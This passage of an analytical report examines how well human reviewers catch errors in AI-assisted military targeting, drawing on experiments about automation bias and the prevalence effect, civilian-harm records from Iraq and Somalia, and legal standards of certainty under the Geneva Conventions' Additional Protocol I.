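Some of this shift would be reasonable if both kinds of mistake were about equally bad, since the best threshold becomes more lenient as errors become rarer. But killing a family by mistake is much worse than sending a file back for another look.

The prevalence effect may be weaker in targeting than in laboratories, because targeting reviewers rarely get prompt and reliable feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when researchers told people after every image whether they had been right. In a face-matching experiment by Papesh and colleagues, the effect appeared only with feedback, and in some classification tasks without feedback, people start to see the rare category more often. But the feedback that targeting reviewers do get could mislead them. If their force records nearly everyone it kills as a militant, reviewers will repeatedly hear that they were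 right to approve, which would probably make them more lenient.

As software becomes more accurate, its errors become rarer and therefore easier to miss. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output, argues that checking highly accurate output can so cost more, and it cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as accuracy improves. More accurate software is still better overall. Suppose an improvement cut wrong recommendations from 100 in 1,000 to 20, and the reviewer's catch rate fell from 64% to 40% because errors had become rarer. Wrong approvals would fall from 36 to 12, though they would have fallen to about 7 if the catch rate had not changed.

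Attention also fades. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of the images. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. An officer deciding on an attack presumably concentrates harder than these volunteers, because they had little at stake, at least for the first few dozen files of a shift.

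### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, and Mosier and Skitka's work from the 1990s is the classic source. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as by approving a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated records risked errors of omission.

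In signal-detection terms, automation bias can lower a reviewer's threshold for approving a target, since a machine's recommendation seems like a reason to say yes. It can also lower d′, the reviewer's ability to tell valid targets from invalid ones, because people who trust the machine look at less of the evidence.

The clearest medical experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

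Even the best readers failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. The experiment resembles targeting in that readers saw the suggestion along with the evidence and had just seen the system do well. However, the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers, and 12 errors in 40 may be more than a system in actual use would make.

Reviewing a target file may be more like checking a written document than reading an X-ray. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians reviewing the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, about what a reviewer with a d′ of 1 catches in the illustration. They were equally bad at catching false statements and missing information. In targeting, the most important fact about a file can be a dissenting report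 that nobody included.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a much milder effect. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The experts performed better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct initial assessment in favour of wrong AI advice. Earlier medical studies reported rates of 6% to 11%.

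The 7% seems to be a share of all the assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't a catch rate and can't be compared directly with the mammogram results. If, hypothetically, one AI estimate in five was badly wrong, 7% of all cases would be 35% of the cases in which the AI could mislead anyone. The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, though the more experienced ones relied on it less.

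It also matters whether a reviewer sees the machine's output before or after making a first decision. *The message matters* summarises research on software that marks possible cancers in medical images. Readers miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly, but when it fails to mark a cancer, they miss more than they would without the software. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reports that over-reliance is particularly strong when the mark is on the screen from the beginning, and weaker when it appears after the reader has made a first decision. A targeting reviewer normally sees the machine's recommendation first, the order that led to stronger over-reliance.

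### West Point cadets and a simulated drone strike

Few experiments use military subjects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who took the same test in 2022. The public group was limited to people aged 25 or under who had been to university.

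Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy, using a guide to wing and tail shapes. Then they got advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They analysed the easier trials, in which participants could check the answer against the guide.

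Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. When the AI's advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public switched, based on the researchers' statistical model.

The cadets may have caught fewer than 92% of the AI's errors, because only people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one count as misled. A cadet who was wrong at first and whom the AI then wrongly confirmed isn't counted. In the practice round, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance. If they did equally well in the test itself, wrong advice would have contradicted only those shares of their first answers, and about 11% of the cadets and 35% of the public who were right at first would then have switched.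 This rough calculation suggests that the cadets' advantage over the public was larger than the published percentages imply.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and familiarity with AI probably explain the cadets' resistance, though they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets also knew more about the task, had more technical education and took the test three years later than the online sample. The researchers' model adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, which makes those two explanations less likely, but other differences between the academy volunteers and the online sample could still explain the result.

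The experiment doesn't show whether the cadets were also better at accepting good advice. In about 45% of all analysed trials in each group, the AI was right and the participant didn't switch, but these seem to include trials where the participant already had the right answer.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues got a very different result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), which simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and with a symbol that marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and participants could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

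The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and 67% of the time in the second, which had 423. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. They reversed their identification less often when they had identified the people as civilians or were confident in it.

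The two experiments differ mainly in what participants could check. The cadets could look at the aircraft and the guide. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory and got no feedback on the robot's accuracy, so deferring to it was understandable. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't model real military procedures, and their participants were not soldiers, so the 58% and 67% can't be taken as forecasts for an operations room. But many targeting decisions are closer to Holbrook's task than to the cadets' test, because an officer can't see on a screen whether a man carrying a phone belongs to an armed group.

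People's own accounts are more reassuring than these experiments. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, many participants said they did not trust a computer's morals, and none of those advised by a robot reported following it blindly. But people often don't notice how much advice has influenced them, and they think harder about a moral dilemma than about their 200th routine file of the day.

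### False matches in face recognition

Checking whether two photographs show the same person resembles the targeting task of confirming that the man in a drone video is the man on the target list. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well 801 untrained people could catch the errors of four commercial face-recognition algorithms. Each reviewer judged 12 pairs of faces with no time limit. Nine pairs showed different people whom an algorithm would wrongly match at some setting, and three showed the same person.

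The researchers grouped the false matches by the strictest setting at which an algorithm would still make them. At the loosest setting, an algorithm wrongly matches about one in 1,000 pairs of different people, and at the strictest, one in a million. Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that appear only at loose settings and 21% of those that also appear at strict ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told matching pairs from non-matching ones, fell from 1.81 to 1.24 at the strict settings. Stricter settings remove the easy errors, so the false matches that remain are between people who look alike.

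Reviewers caught about 80% of the hardest false matches in the test, but they also rejected a third of the true matches. If reviewers with the same d′ of 1.24 had to approve 95% of the true matches, as in the table above, they would catch only about 34% of the false ones.

The stricter setting is still much safer overall. Suppose an algorithm compares ten million pairs of different people. At the setting that produces one false match in 1,000, it would make 10,000 false matches, and reviewers with these error rates would accept roughly 900. At one in 100,000, it would make 100 false matches, and they would accept perhaps 20 to 30. Reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors at the strict setting, about three-quarters instead of about nine-tenths, but the software makes far fewer errors.

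The 80% is probably too high for targeting. Edakoth and colleagues used sharp, well-lit portraits and did not tell reviewers what the algorithm had decided, so there was no automation bias. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to say "different", whereas most recommendations on a target list are supposed to be right. But the reviewers had no training, and the researchers picked the most similar faces within each setting. Trained examiners would probably do better if the drone video were clear enough to show a face.

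*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* summarises five experiments in which Carragher and Hancock showed people the algorithm's answer. This help made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. They overruled it when it was right and failed to correct it when it was wrong. Removing a military reviewer on this basis would be reasonable only if the algorithm's accuracy were known, as it was in these experiments, and both kinds of mistake were equally bad. A reviewer who rejects many right recommendations lowers overall accuracy but may still save lives.

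### Time pressure and fatigue

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants gave a first answer, then saw a simulated system's decision, knowing the system was right 92.3% of the time. The system improved their accuracy most when they had only two seconds, which is consistent with relying on it more under time pressure. At every speed they remained less accurate than the system alone, and they did worse when it was wrong.

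Rosbach and colleagues also put their pathologists under time pressure for half of the images. Time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn correct assessments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the experts moved further towards the AI's number. They note that some earlier experiments found that hurried people rely more on automation, while others found that they rely on it less.

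These results show that speed can make a review worse, but they don't establish how many seconds a military target needs. People comparing two faces have all the relevant information on the screen, and without a time limit they usually decide in five or six seconds. Checking a target may require listening to a phone call or requesting a new satellite image, and concentrating harder doesn't make either faster. The 20 seconds that one Israeli officer described would be ample for comparing faces but far too short for checking an intercepted call. Kahn and colleagues, citing Washington Post reporting, think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

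Fatigue may make reviewers worse at judging their own accuracy before it makes them less accurate. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) had 36 trained American service members search sonar images of the seabed for threats during more than 24 hours without sleep. Software marked possible targets, but it missed some and raised some false alarms. The participants' accuracy with the software held steady, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less.

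This is one of the few experiments to test professionals on a realistic copy of their own task. The participants worked without the software only once, while they were still alert, so the experiment can't show whether the software kept their accuracy up. They became worse at judging whether their own answers were right, which matters in targeting because commanders rely on reviewers to say which files they are unsure about.

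### Does it help to show how confident the software is?

Reviewers could use a model's confidence scores to decide which recommendations to check most closely. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people were better at judging when to trust a model if they could see its confidence. But in an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants also reported more confidence in their own decisions when the AI expressed certainty. The AI's stated certainty affected their confidence more than whether its advice was correct.

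The cadets also reacted to such signals, changing their answer in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public responded about the same to both labels. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the labels were accurate. But the labels were assigned at random and had no connection to whether the advice was right, and the cadets had no way to know that.

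Some designs use the software's confidence to decide what people review. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment in which the software's answer stood whenever its confidence was above a threshold, and people rated only the rest. This focuses human effort on the least certain answers, but it would be dangerous with software as overconfident as the US Air Force's experimental program, because nearly all of the mistakes could bypass the reviewers. Even with well-calibrated software, one in ten of the unreviewed recommendations scored at 90% would be wrong.

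### Raising the catch rate

Reviewers would probably do better if they wrote down their own judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation. In most of the experiments above, participants gave a first answer before they saw the advice, so the results may understate how often people follow a recommendation they see before answering.

Training and practice also help. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners scored 2.31 on detection and novices 1.32. These scores are probably d′ values. If so, and if both groups approved 95% of the right recommendations, the screeners would make 25 wrong approvals in the illustration and the novices 63. A computer aid improved only the novices' results. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a simulated mine-detection task in which participants' accuracy without an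 aid rose from 70% in one block of trials to 84% in another, slightly above the 81% and 82% they achieved with automated target recognition.

A warning is easier to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to take on an AI system's bias. But people still deferred to Holbrook's robot after it told them it could make mistakes, so a one-sentence warning at the top of the screen is unlikely to be enough.

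Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. If two people with a d′ of 1 each had to approve a file, and judged it independently, 55 of the 100 wrong recommendations would still get through instead of 74, and they would reject 43 more lawful targets. Real pairs may do worse. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for the prevalence effect, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down, but only one worked: mixing in short bursts with many targets and telling people how they had done. It also produced more false alarms, which are a serious drawback in breast screening but usually acceptable in targeting, where a reviewer's false alarm means another look at a lawful target.

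A force could also plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. If a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted wrong recommendations, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, and the true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. The test must also include correct recommendations that look suspicious and count how many the reviewer rejects. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The force must plant errors only in exercises, or in a system that removes them before anyone can act on them, because a reviewer who misses one in a live list has approved an attack on a protected person or place.

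## Does AI-assisted targeting make more mistakes than people alone?

Nobody has measured this directly. Reviewers miss many of the software's errors, but armed forces also attacked the wrong people before they had such software, and did so far more often than they admitted. AI could plausibly prevent some such mistakes. It also lets a force carry out more attacks, so the number of mistakes can go up even if a smaller share of attacks go wrong.

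### How AI could save civilians

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) makes the most detailed case for AI. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote it at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, after analysing about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Some were misidentifications, in which forces attacked civilians they mistook for a military target. The rest were collateral damage, mostly to civilians the attackers had not noticed. About half the incidents were misidentifications, but American forces in Afghanistan assumed that collateral damage was the whole problem and chose their precautions accordingly. The number of incidents kept rising between 2006 and 2008.

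Lewis and Ilachinski propose automatic alerts. Software could warn a drone operator that someone has entered the area around the target, which operators often miss because they zoom in just before firing. It could compare the images used to estimate civilian harm with the latest ones and flag changes, such as extra cars beside a building. It could also detect that it has switched to tracking a different vehicle, or recognise a red cross or red crescent on a roof. Australia's armed forces have tested symbol recognition in field experiments.

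These alerts give people reasons not to attack, whereas a system like Lavender identifies people to attack. A false alarm would usually only delay a strike. The greater danger is that operators treat the absence of an alert as clearance to strike, much as some Maven users reportedly expected the software to flag outdated records. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* identifies 12 pathways to civilian harm and argues that AI could help at least partly with all of them. But it did not test working tools, and in 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military acquiring equipment to protect civilians.

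Palantir has since demonstrated a tool of this kind. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes how the tool searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing, using the global no-strike list and other lists that the user chooses. Because the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir also wants to use phone locations, social media and reports from aid workers, which analysts have no time to read. A search of public websites could well have found the school in Minab, which a search of an old official list might have missed.

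Supporters also argue that software can relieve overworked analysts. *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, a newsletter post in favour of AI targeting, attributes civilian deaths to too many sources, too few analysts and too little time. Software doesn't tire over the course of a day, but if it produces five times as many files, the analysts who check them will be no less tired.

Retired general David Deptula, who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he embraces such tools. He complained that in 2015 it could take more than 45 days to get a target in Syria approved, because the rules sometimes required certainty that there would be no collateral damage. A tool that gives commanders this assurance sooner would protect civilians in each strike and also allow more strikes. But Deptula would not use these tools in a war with China, where there might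 be tens of thousands of targets a day.

### The record without AI

The American-led air war against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria is a useful comparison because it ran for more than three years before Maven's algorithms arrived there in December 2017. For *The Uncounted*, a New York Times Magazine investigation, Khan and Gopal (2017) visited the sites of all 103 air strikes carried out in three areas of northern Iraq while ISIS held them. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble and mapped which houses ISIS had used.

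Khan and Gopal found that one in five strikes had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. In about half of the deadly strikes, Khan and Gopal found no discernible ISIS target nearby, so roughly one strike in ten killed civilians without an apparent military target. This is a rough minimum for the share of wrong targets, since it omits strikes on empty civilian buildings.

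The Iraqi air force may have carried out some of the 103 strikes. But American analysts closely matched 30 of them to the coalition's own log, and six of those had killed civilians, again one in five. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 39%. In at least one case, an informant had reported an ISIS mortar near the rail yard in Qaiyara, but it had gone by the time the coalition attacked. The strike killed most of a family. Faster processing might have saved them, which is a point in favour of AI.

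Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, examined 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties between 2014 and January 2018. According to these records, misidentification played a part in only 4% of cases. But at the sites the New York Times visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of deaths and injuries. Military investigators had interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two cases.

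Khan found that many misidentifications came from confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for an existing belief. In 2016, operators looking for an ISIS explosives factory in Syria saw white bags in a compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. The building was probably a cotton gin. Misidentification was just as common in strikes planned long in advance as in hurried ones, so overload cannot be the whole explanation. Software might help if it showed analysts evidence against their theory, but it could make the problem worse by finding more evidence for it.

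Lavender's reported error share of 10% doesn't show that it did about as well as people did in Iraq, because the two figures come from very different methods. Israeli staff checked Lavender's names against their own intelligence, while Khan and Gopal visited the sites of strikes and found that strikes that killed civilians were 31 times as common as the coalition had acknowledged. Checking Lavender's targets on the ground would probably have revealed more errors too.

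People also made the best-known recent mistake. On August 29, 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, the American military mistook a driver for a suicide bomber and hit his car with a drone strike. The strike killed ten civilians, including an aid worker for an American charity and seven children in his family, according to *Mistakes in War* (2024). Lewis and Ilachinski think an alert about people near the car might have given the decision-makers time to look again. They also point out that the car had stopped at the charity's premises that day. American analysts look for visits to suspicious places but have no equivalent procedure for visits that suggest innocence.

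Finding a tool that would have prevented a known mistake is easier than showing how it would perform across thousands of strikes. The charity's address would have helped in Kabul only if someone had put it in a database, and an analyst could have used that database without AI. Forces have also reduced harm without AI. In 2009 the international force in Afghanistan started to analyse its incidents and change its rules in response, and civilian harm fell by 20% within a year.

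### Somalia before and after Maven

The only published before-and-after figures come from Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (2026), an Airwars article by Namir Shabibi, reports that Maven's models reached Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces, in December 2017. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), compares alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The table shows Airwars' figures from the article, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and deaths per strike calculated from them.

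| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and the higher average toll per strike for about 19. If the average toll had not changed, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

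The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but the increase could be chance. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap this large would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

The main difficulty is that the rules changed in the same year. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. Each change could have led to more strikes, and more harm per strike, without any AI. Shabibi acknowledges these factors.

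Trump's designation came before Maven did, so the looser rules already applied in the last part of the "before" period. Comparing only that part with the period after Maven's arrival would be better than the published comparison because it would remove much of the effect of the rule change, although it would leave even fewer strikes to count.

Later years also suggest that policy strongly influences the number of strikes. Common Dreams reports 63 American strikes in Somalia in 2019 but only 51 in President Biden's four years in office, when Maven was more advanced. In 2026 there were at least 104 by the end of November, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

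Choosing different baseline years can even reverse the result. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives Airwars' totals by presidency. Under Bush and Obama, 67 strikes and ground operations killed at least 59 civilians, or 0.88 per action. In Trump's first term, 276 actions killed at least 134, or 0.49 per action. The lower rate is hardly evidence that Maven made strikes safer, because the totals combine raids with air strikes and spread a small number of early actions over a decade.

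The underlying counts are uncertain too. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the collection method may have changed during the second period. Airwars also puts the minimum death toll from declared or likely American actions since 2007 at 91, yet the figures for just the four years around Maven's arrival total 104. The larger number presumably includes strikes for which American responsibility is only alleged, and some of the increase may come from these.

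Official figures cannot show whether AI-assisted targeting makes more mistakes than people alone. The Intercept (2020) reported that by February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. In 2025, the command stopped publishing casualty estimates for its strikes.

The military also keeps secret which strikes Maven helped with. If it contributed to only some of the 153, the average for all of them could hide a large effect in either direction. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somalia figures don't support that claim, but they don't refute it, since the looser rules might have led to even more deaths without Maven. The figures also concern Maven's first models, which were much less accurate than current ones.

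One strike outside Somalia shows how AI can cause harm that people alone would not have caused. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi writes that the attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the people who ordered the attack were wrong about who was in it.

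### A lower rate and a higher total

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force without AI carries out 1,000 strikes and hits the wrong target in 2% of them, making 20 mistakes. With AI, its error rate halves to 1%, but it carries out 5,000 strikes and makes 50 mistakes.

AI prevents ten mistakes among the 1,000 strikes that would have happened anyway, but the additional 4,000 strikes add 40. With five times as many strikes, the total number of mistakes would fall only if the error rate dropped below 0.4%, a fifth of its original level. The additional strikes are also probably worse than average, because they come from further down the target list.

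A force may also use AI to attack the same targets faster. If it would attack all 5,000 targets in five months without AI and in one month with it, AI would raise monthly mistakes from 20 to 50 but cut the total for the war from 100 to 50. That is a strong argument for AI if the list of targets is fixed, but in practice the list tends to grow. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a Washington Post investigation that found Israel used AI to keep up the pace of its strikes in Gaza after it had run through the targets compiled before the war.

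A higher total could be justified if the extra strikes prevented more harm than they caused and no safer method would have achieved the same result. Deptula argues this way about a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, asking how many people died because he survived. Destroying 40 rocket launchers about to fire on a town might well save more people than the mistakes kill. Bombing junior militants at home is much harder to defend this way, and according to the NZ Herald, automation made it easier to generate large numbers of such targets in Gaza. Even when the strikes prevent more harm than they cause, the people who benefit often aren't those living near the targets. Whether the law of armed conflict considers such totals is a separate question.

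Lewis is sceptical that militaries use better technology to reduce the total. He told Khan that with precision weapons, "we don't use them to buy down risk for civilians" but to make attacks that might not have been possible before. AI that makes each attack look safer could also lead to more attacks.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would compare people with and without the software on the same kinds of targets, in the same places and under the same rules. Armed forces could run this test in exercises by giving matched teams identical files whose correct answers the organisers know. In real operations, they could introduce the software in some units before others and compare how error rates change in each group. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so the public record there includes too few strikes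 without it for either comparison.

Investigators would have to examine AI-assisted and human-run strikes equally closely. If they visited the sites of human-run strikes but relied on aerial video for AI-assisted ones, the difference in method alone could make AI look many times safer. The teams working without AI should also have good procedures and enough time, since comparing AI with exhausted analysts would show only whether it is better than a bad alternative. The teams using AI should work at the pace commanders expect of them.

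Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer, argues in an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026) that Israel's lax rules of engagement probably explain more of the civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias does. But some people familiar with the Israeli military told reporters that automation had helped bring about the looser limits on civilian casualties. If they are right, a study that adjusted for changes in the rules would miss part of AI's effect. This concern does not apply to Somalia, where the rules changed before Maven arrived.

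Comparing AI-assisted targeting with people alone would require data on many strikes. Researchers would need about 200 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in civilian harm from 20% of strikes to 10%. They would need about 2,300 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in wrong targets from 2% to 1%. They would also need records of these outcomes, but *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that the US military lacks the structures to monitor trends in civilian harm over time.

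## How sure must a commander be before an attack?

No treaty specifies how certain a commander must be that a target is lawful. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that contains the main rules on attacks, requires attackers to check their targets and to treat doubtful cases as civilian, but it doesn't define how much doubt is too much. Governments, judges and scholars have since offered several answers, but few of them considered a force that knows in advance that one in ten of its target recommendations is wrong.

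### Article 57, clause by clause

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Because this duty is not limited to attacks, it arguably applies to building a target list or fielding new software long before anyone fires. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the duty assumes an attacker can foresee how a system will behave. On that view, a force that uses software it has not properly tested breaches the duty even if the software makes no mistakes.

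Under the second paragraph, those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, as a hospital does. This duty applies to planners as well as the commander who gives final approval, so it should also apply to an officer who sets the approval threshold for a target list. Two further clauses require planners and commanders to choose weapons and methods that limit incidental harm to civilians, and to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive harm.

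An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one. This rule is simple to apply when a drone operator sees children in the yard, but harder when a force learns on the third day of a campaign that a tenth of the remaining targets are wrong, because it is not yet apparent which ones. Read literally, the duty to cancel does not apply to any single target on the list. The duty to verify still applies to each one, and it has become more demanding because the force now knows that another check would find many errors.

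Article 57 also requires warnings where circumstances permit, and it requires an attacker choosing between targets of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least. Lawyers usually discuss this last rule in connection with bystanders, but it could also apply to mistaken identity. If two warehouses would be equally useful to destroy, but the evidence that one is a military target is much weaker, attacking the other first is safer for civilians.

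### When in doubt

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If any doubt at all triggered these presumptions, they would forbid nearly every attack based on a probability score, since even a score of 99% leaves some doubt.

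Hardly anyone reads the rules that way. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, point out that states have always attacked targets despite some doubt. The delegates who negotiated the Protocol rejected a proposal from Belgium and the United Kingdom to let the presumption lapse once there were reasonable grounds to think a person was about to commit a hostile act, and they set no other threshold. The United Kingdom later declared that the presumption applies only in cases of "substantial doubt", and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

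The Protocol had 174 parties in 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023), but the United States, Israel and Iran were not among them. In the wars in Gaza and Iran, these states are therefore bound by customary law, the practices that states generally follow and accept as legally required. The duty to verify targets is probably part of customary law, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups.

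The status of the doubt rule is less clear, especially for objects. Two groups of experts, one on air and missile warfare and one on cyber operations, accepted a presumption of civilian status for people but not for objects. This matters for software such as the Gospel, which recommends buildings as targets.

The United States changed its position in July 2023. Since 2015, it had denied in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), the revised text recognises a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. In the Lieber Institute's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts question whether customary law requires this, but the Manual is the Pentagon's guidance to American forces either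 way.

### Four standards of certainty

Before firing, American troops in Afghanistan and Iraq had to make a "positive identification", which their instructions defined as a "reasonable certainty" that the target was legitimate. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) treats positive identification as part of the precautions necessary in any attack. Schmitt and Schauss think this confuses law with policy, since the phrase comes from rules of engagement, which can be stricter than the law. Neither the instructions nor the scholars give a figure for reasonable certainty. A soldier in a firefight who is wrong one time in ten might count as reasonably certain, but the term fits badly for an analyst with the same error rate who could have removed much of the doubt with another hour's work.

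The second standard comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. In its 2003 judgment, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors must show a reasonable person in the attacker's circumstances could not have believed the victim was a combatant. If 90% of a system's recommendations are right, a reasonable person could usually believe any one of them, so a commander who followed it would be hard to convict. But the tribunal was deciding when to punish someone for a war crime. A commander who asks only whether a court could convict him is using far too low a standard, because an attack can breach Article 57 without being a crime.

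A 2013 US policy for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. A 10% chance of hitting the wrong person fails this test. The policy shows that a force can work to a strict standard, at least when it carries out few strikes and has time to watch each target, but not that the law requires that standard everywhere.

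The Law of War Manual, by contrast, rejects any fixed standard of proof. Commanders must have "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, must take feasible precautions to verify it, and may then attack "even if they have some doubt". They may not rely on speculation, such as treating someone as a target only because he is a man of military age. A recommendation from a system that is right nine times in ten is much better than speculation, so it could support an honest belief.

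In the Lieber Institute's *What's In a Presumption?*, Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, imagines a commander who honestly believes a target is lawful when no reasonable commander would have believed it. It is unclear whether good faith is enough to overcome the presumption or whether the belief must also be reasonable given the facts. This matters for automation bias because an officer who trusts a machine too much can still be sincere.

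### Tiers, scales and formulas

In earlier work that Schmitt and Schauss summarise, Corn proposed more specific thresholds, borrowed from the tiers of proof that American courts use to judge police searches. Attacking enemy soldiers or their equipment would require only "reasonable suspicion". Attacking buildings normally used by civilians would require "probable cause", and attacking civilians thought to be fighting would require a "preponderance" of the information, which usually means more likely than not. Attacking unconventional targets far from the battlefield would require something like "clear and convincing" proof.

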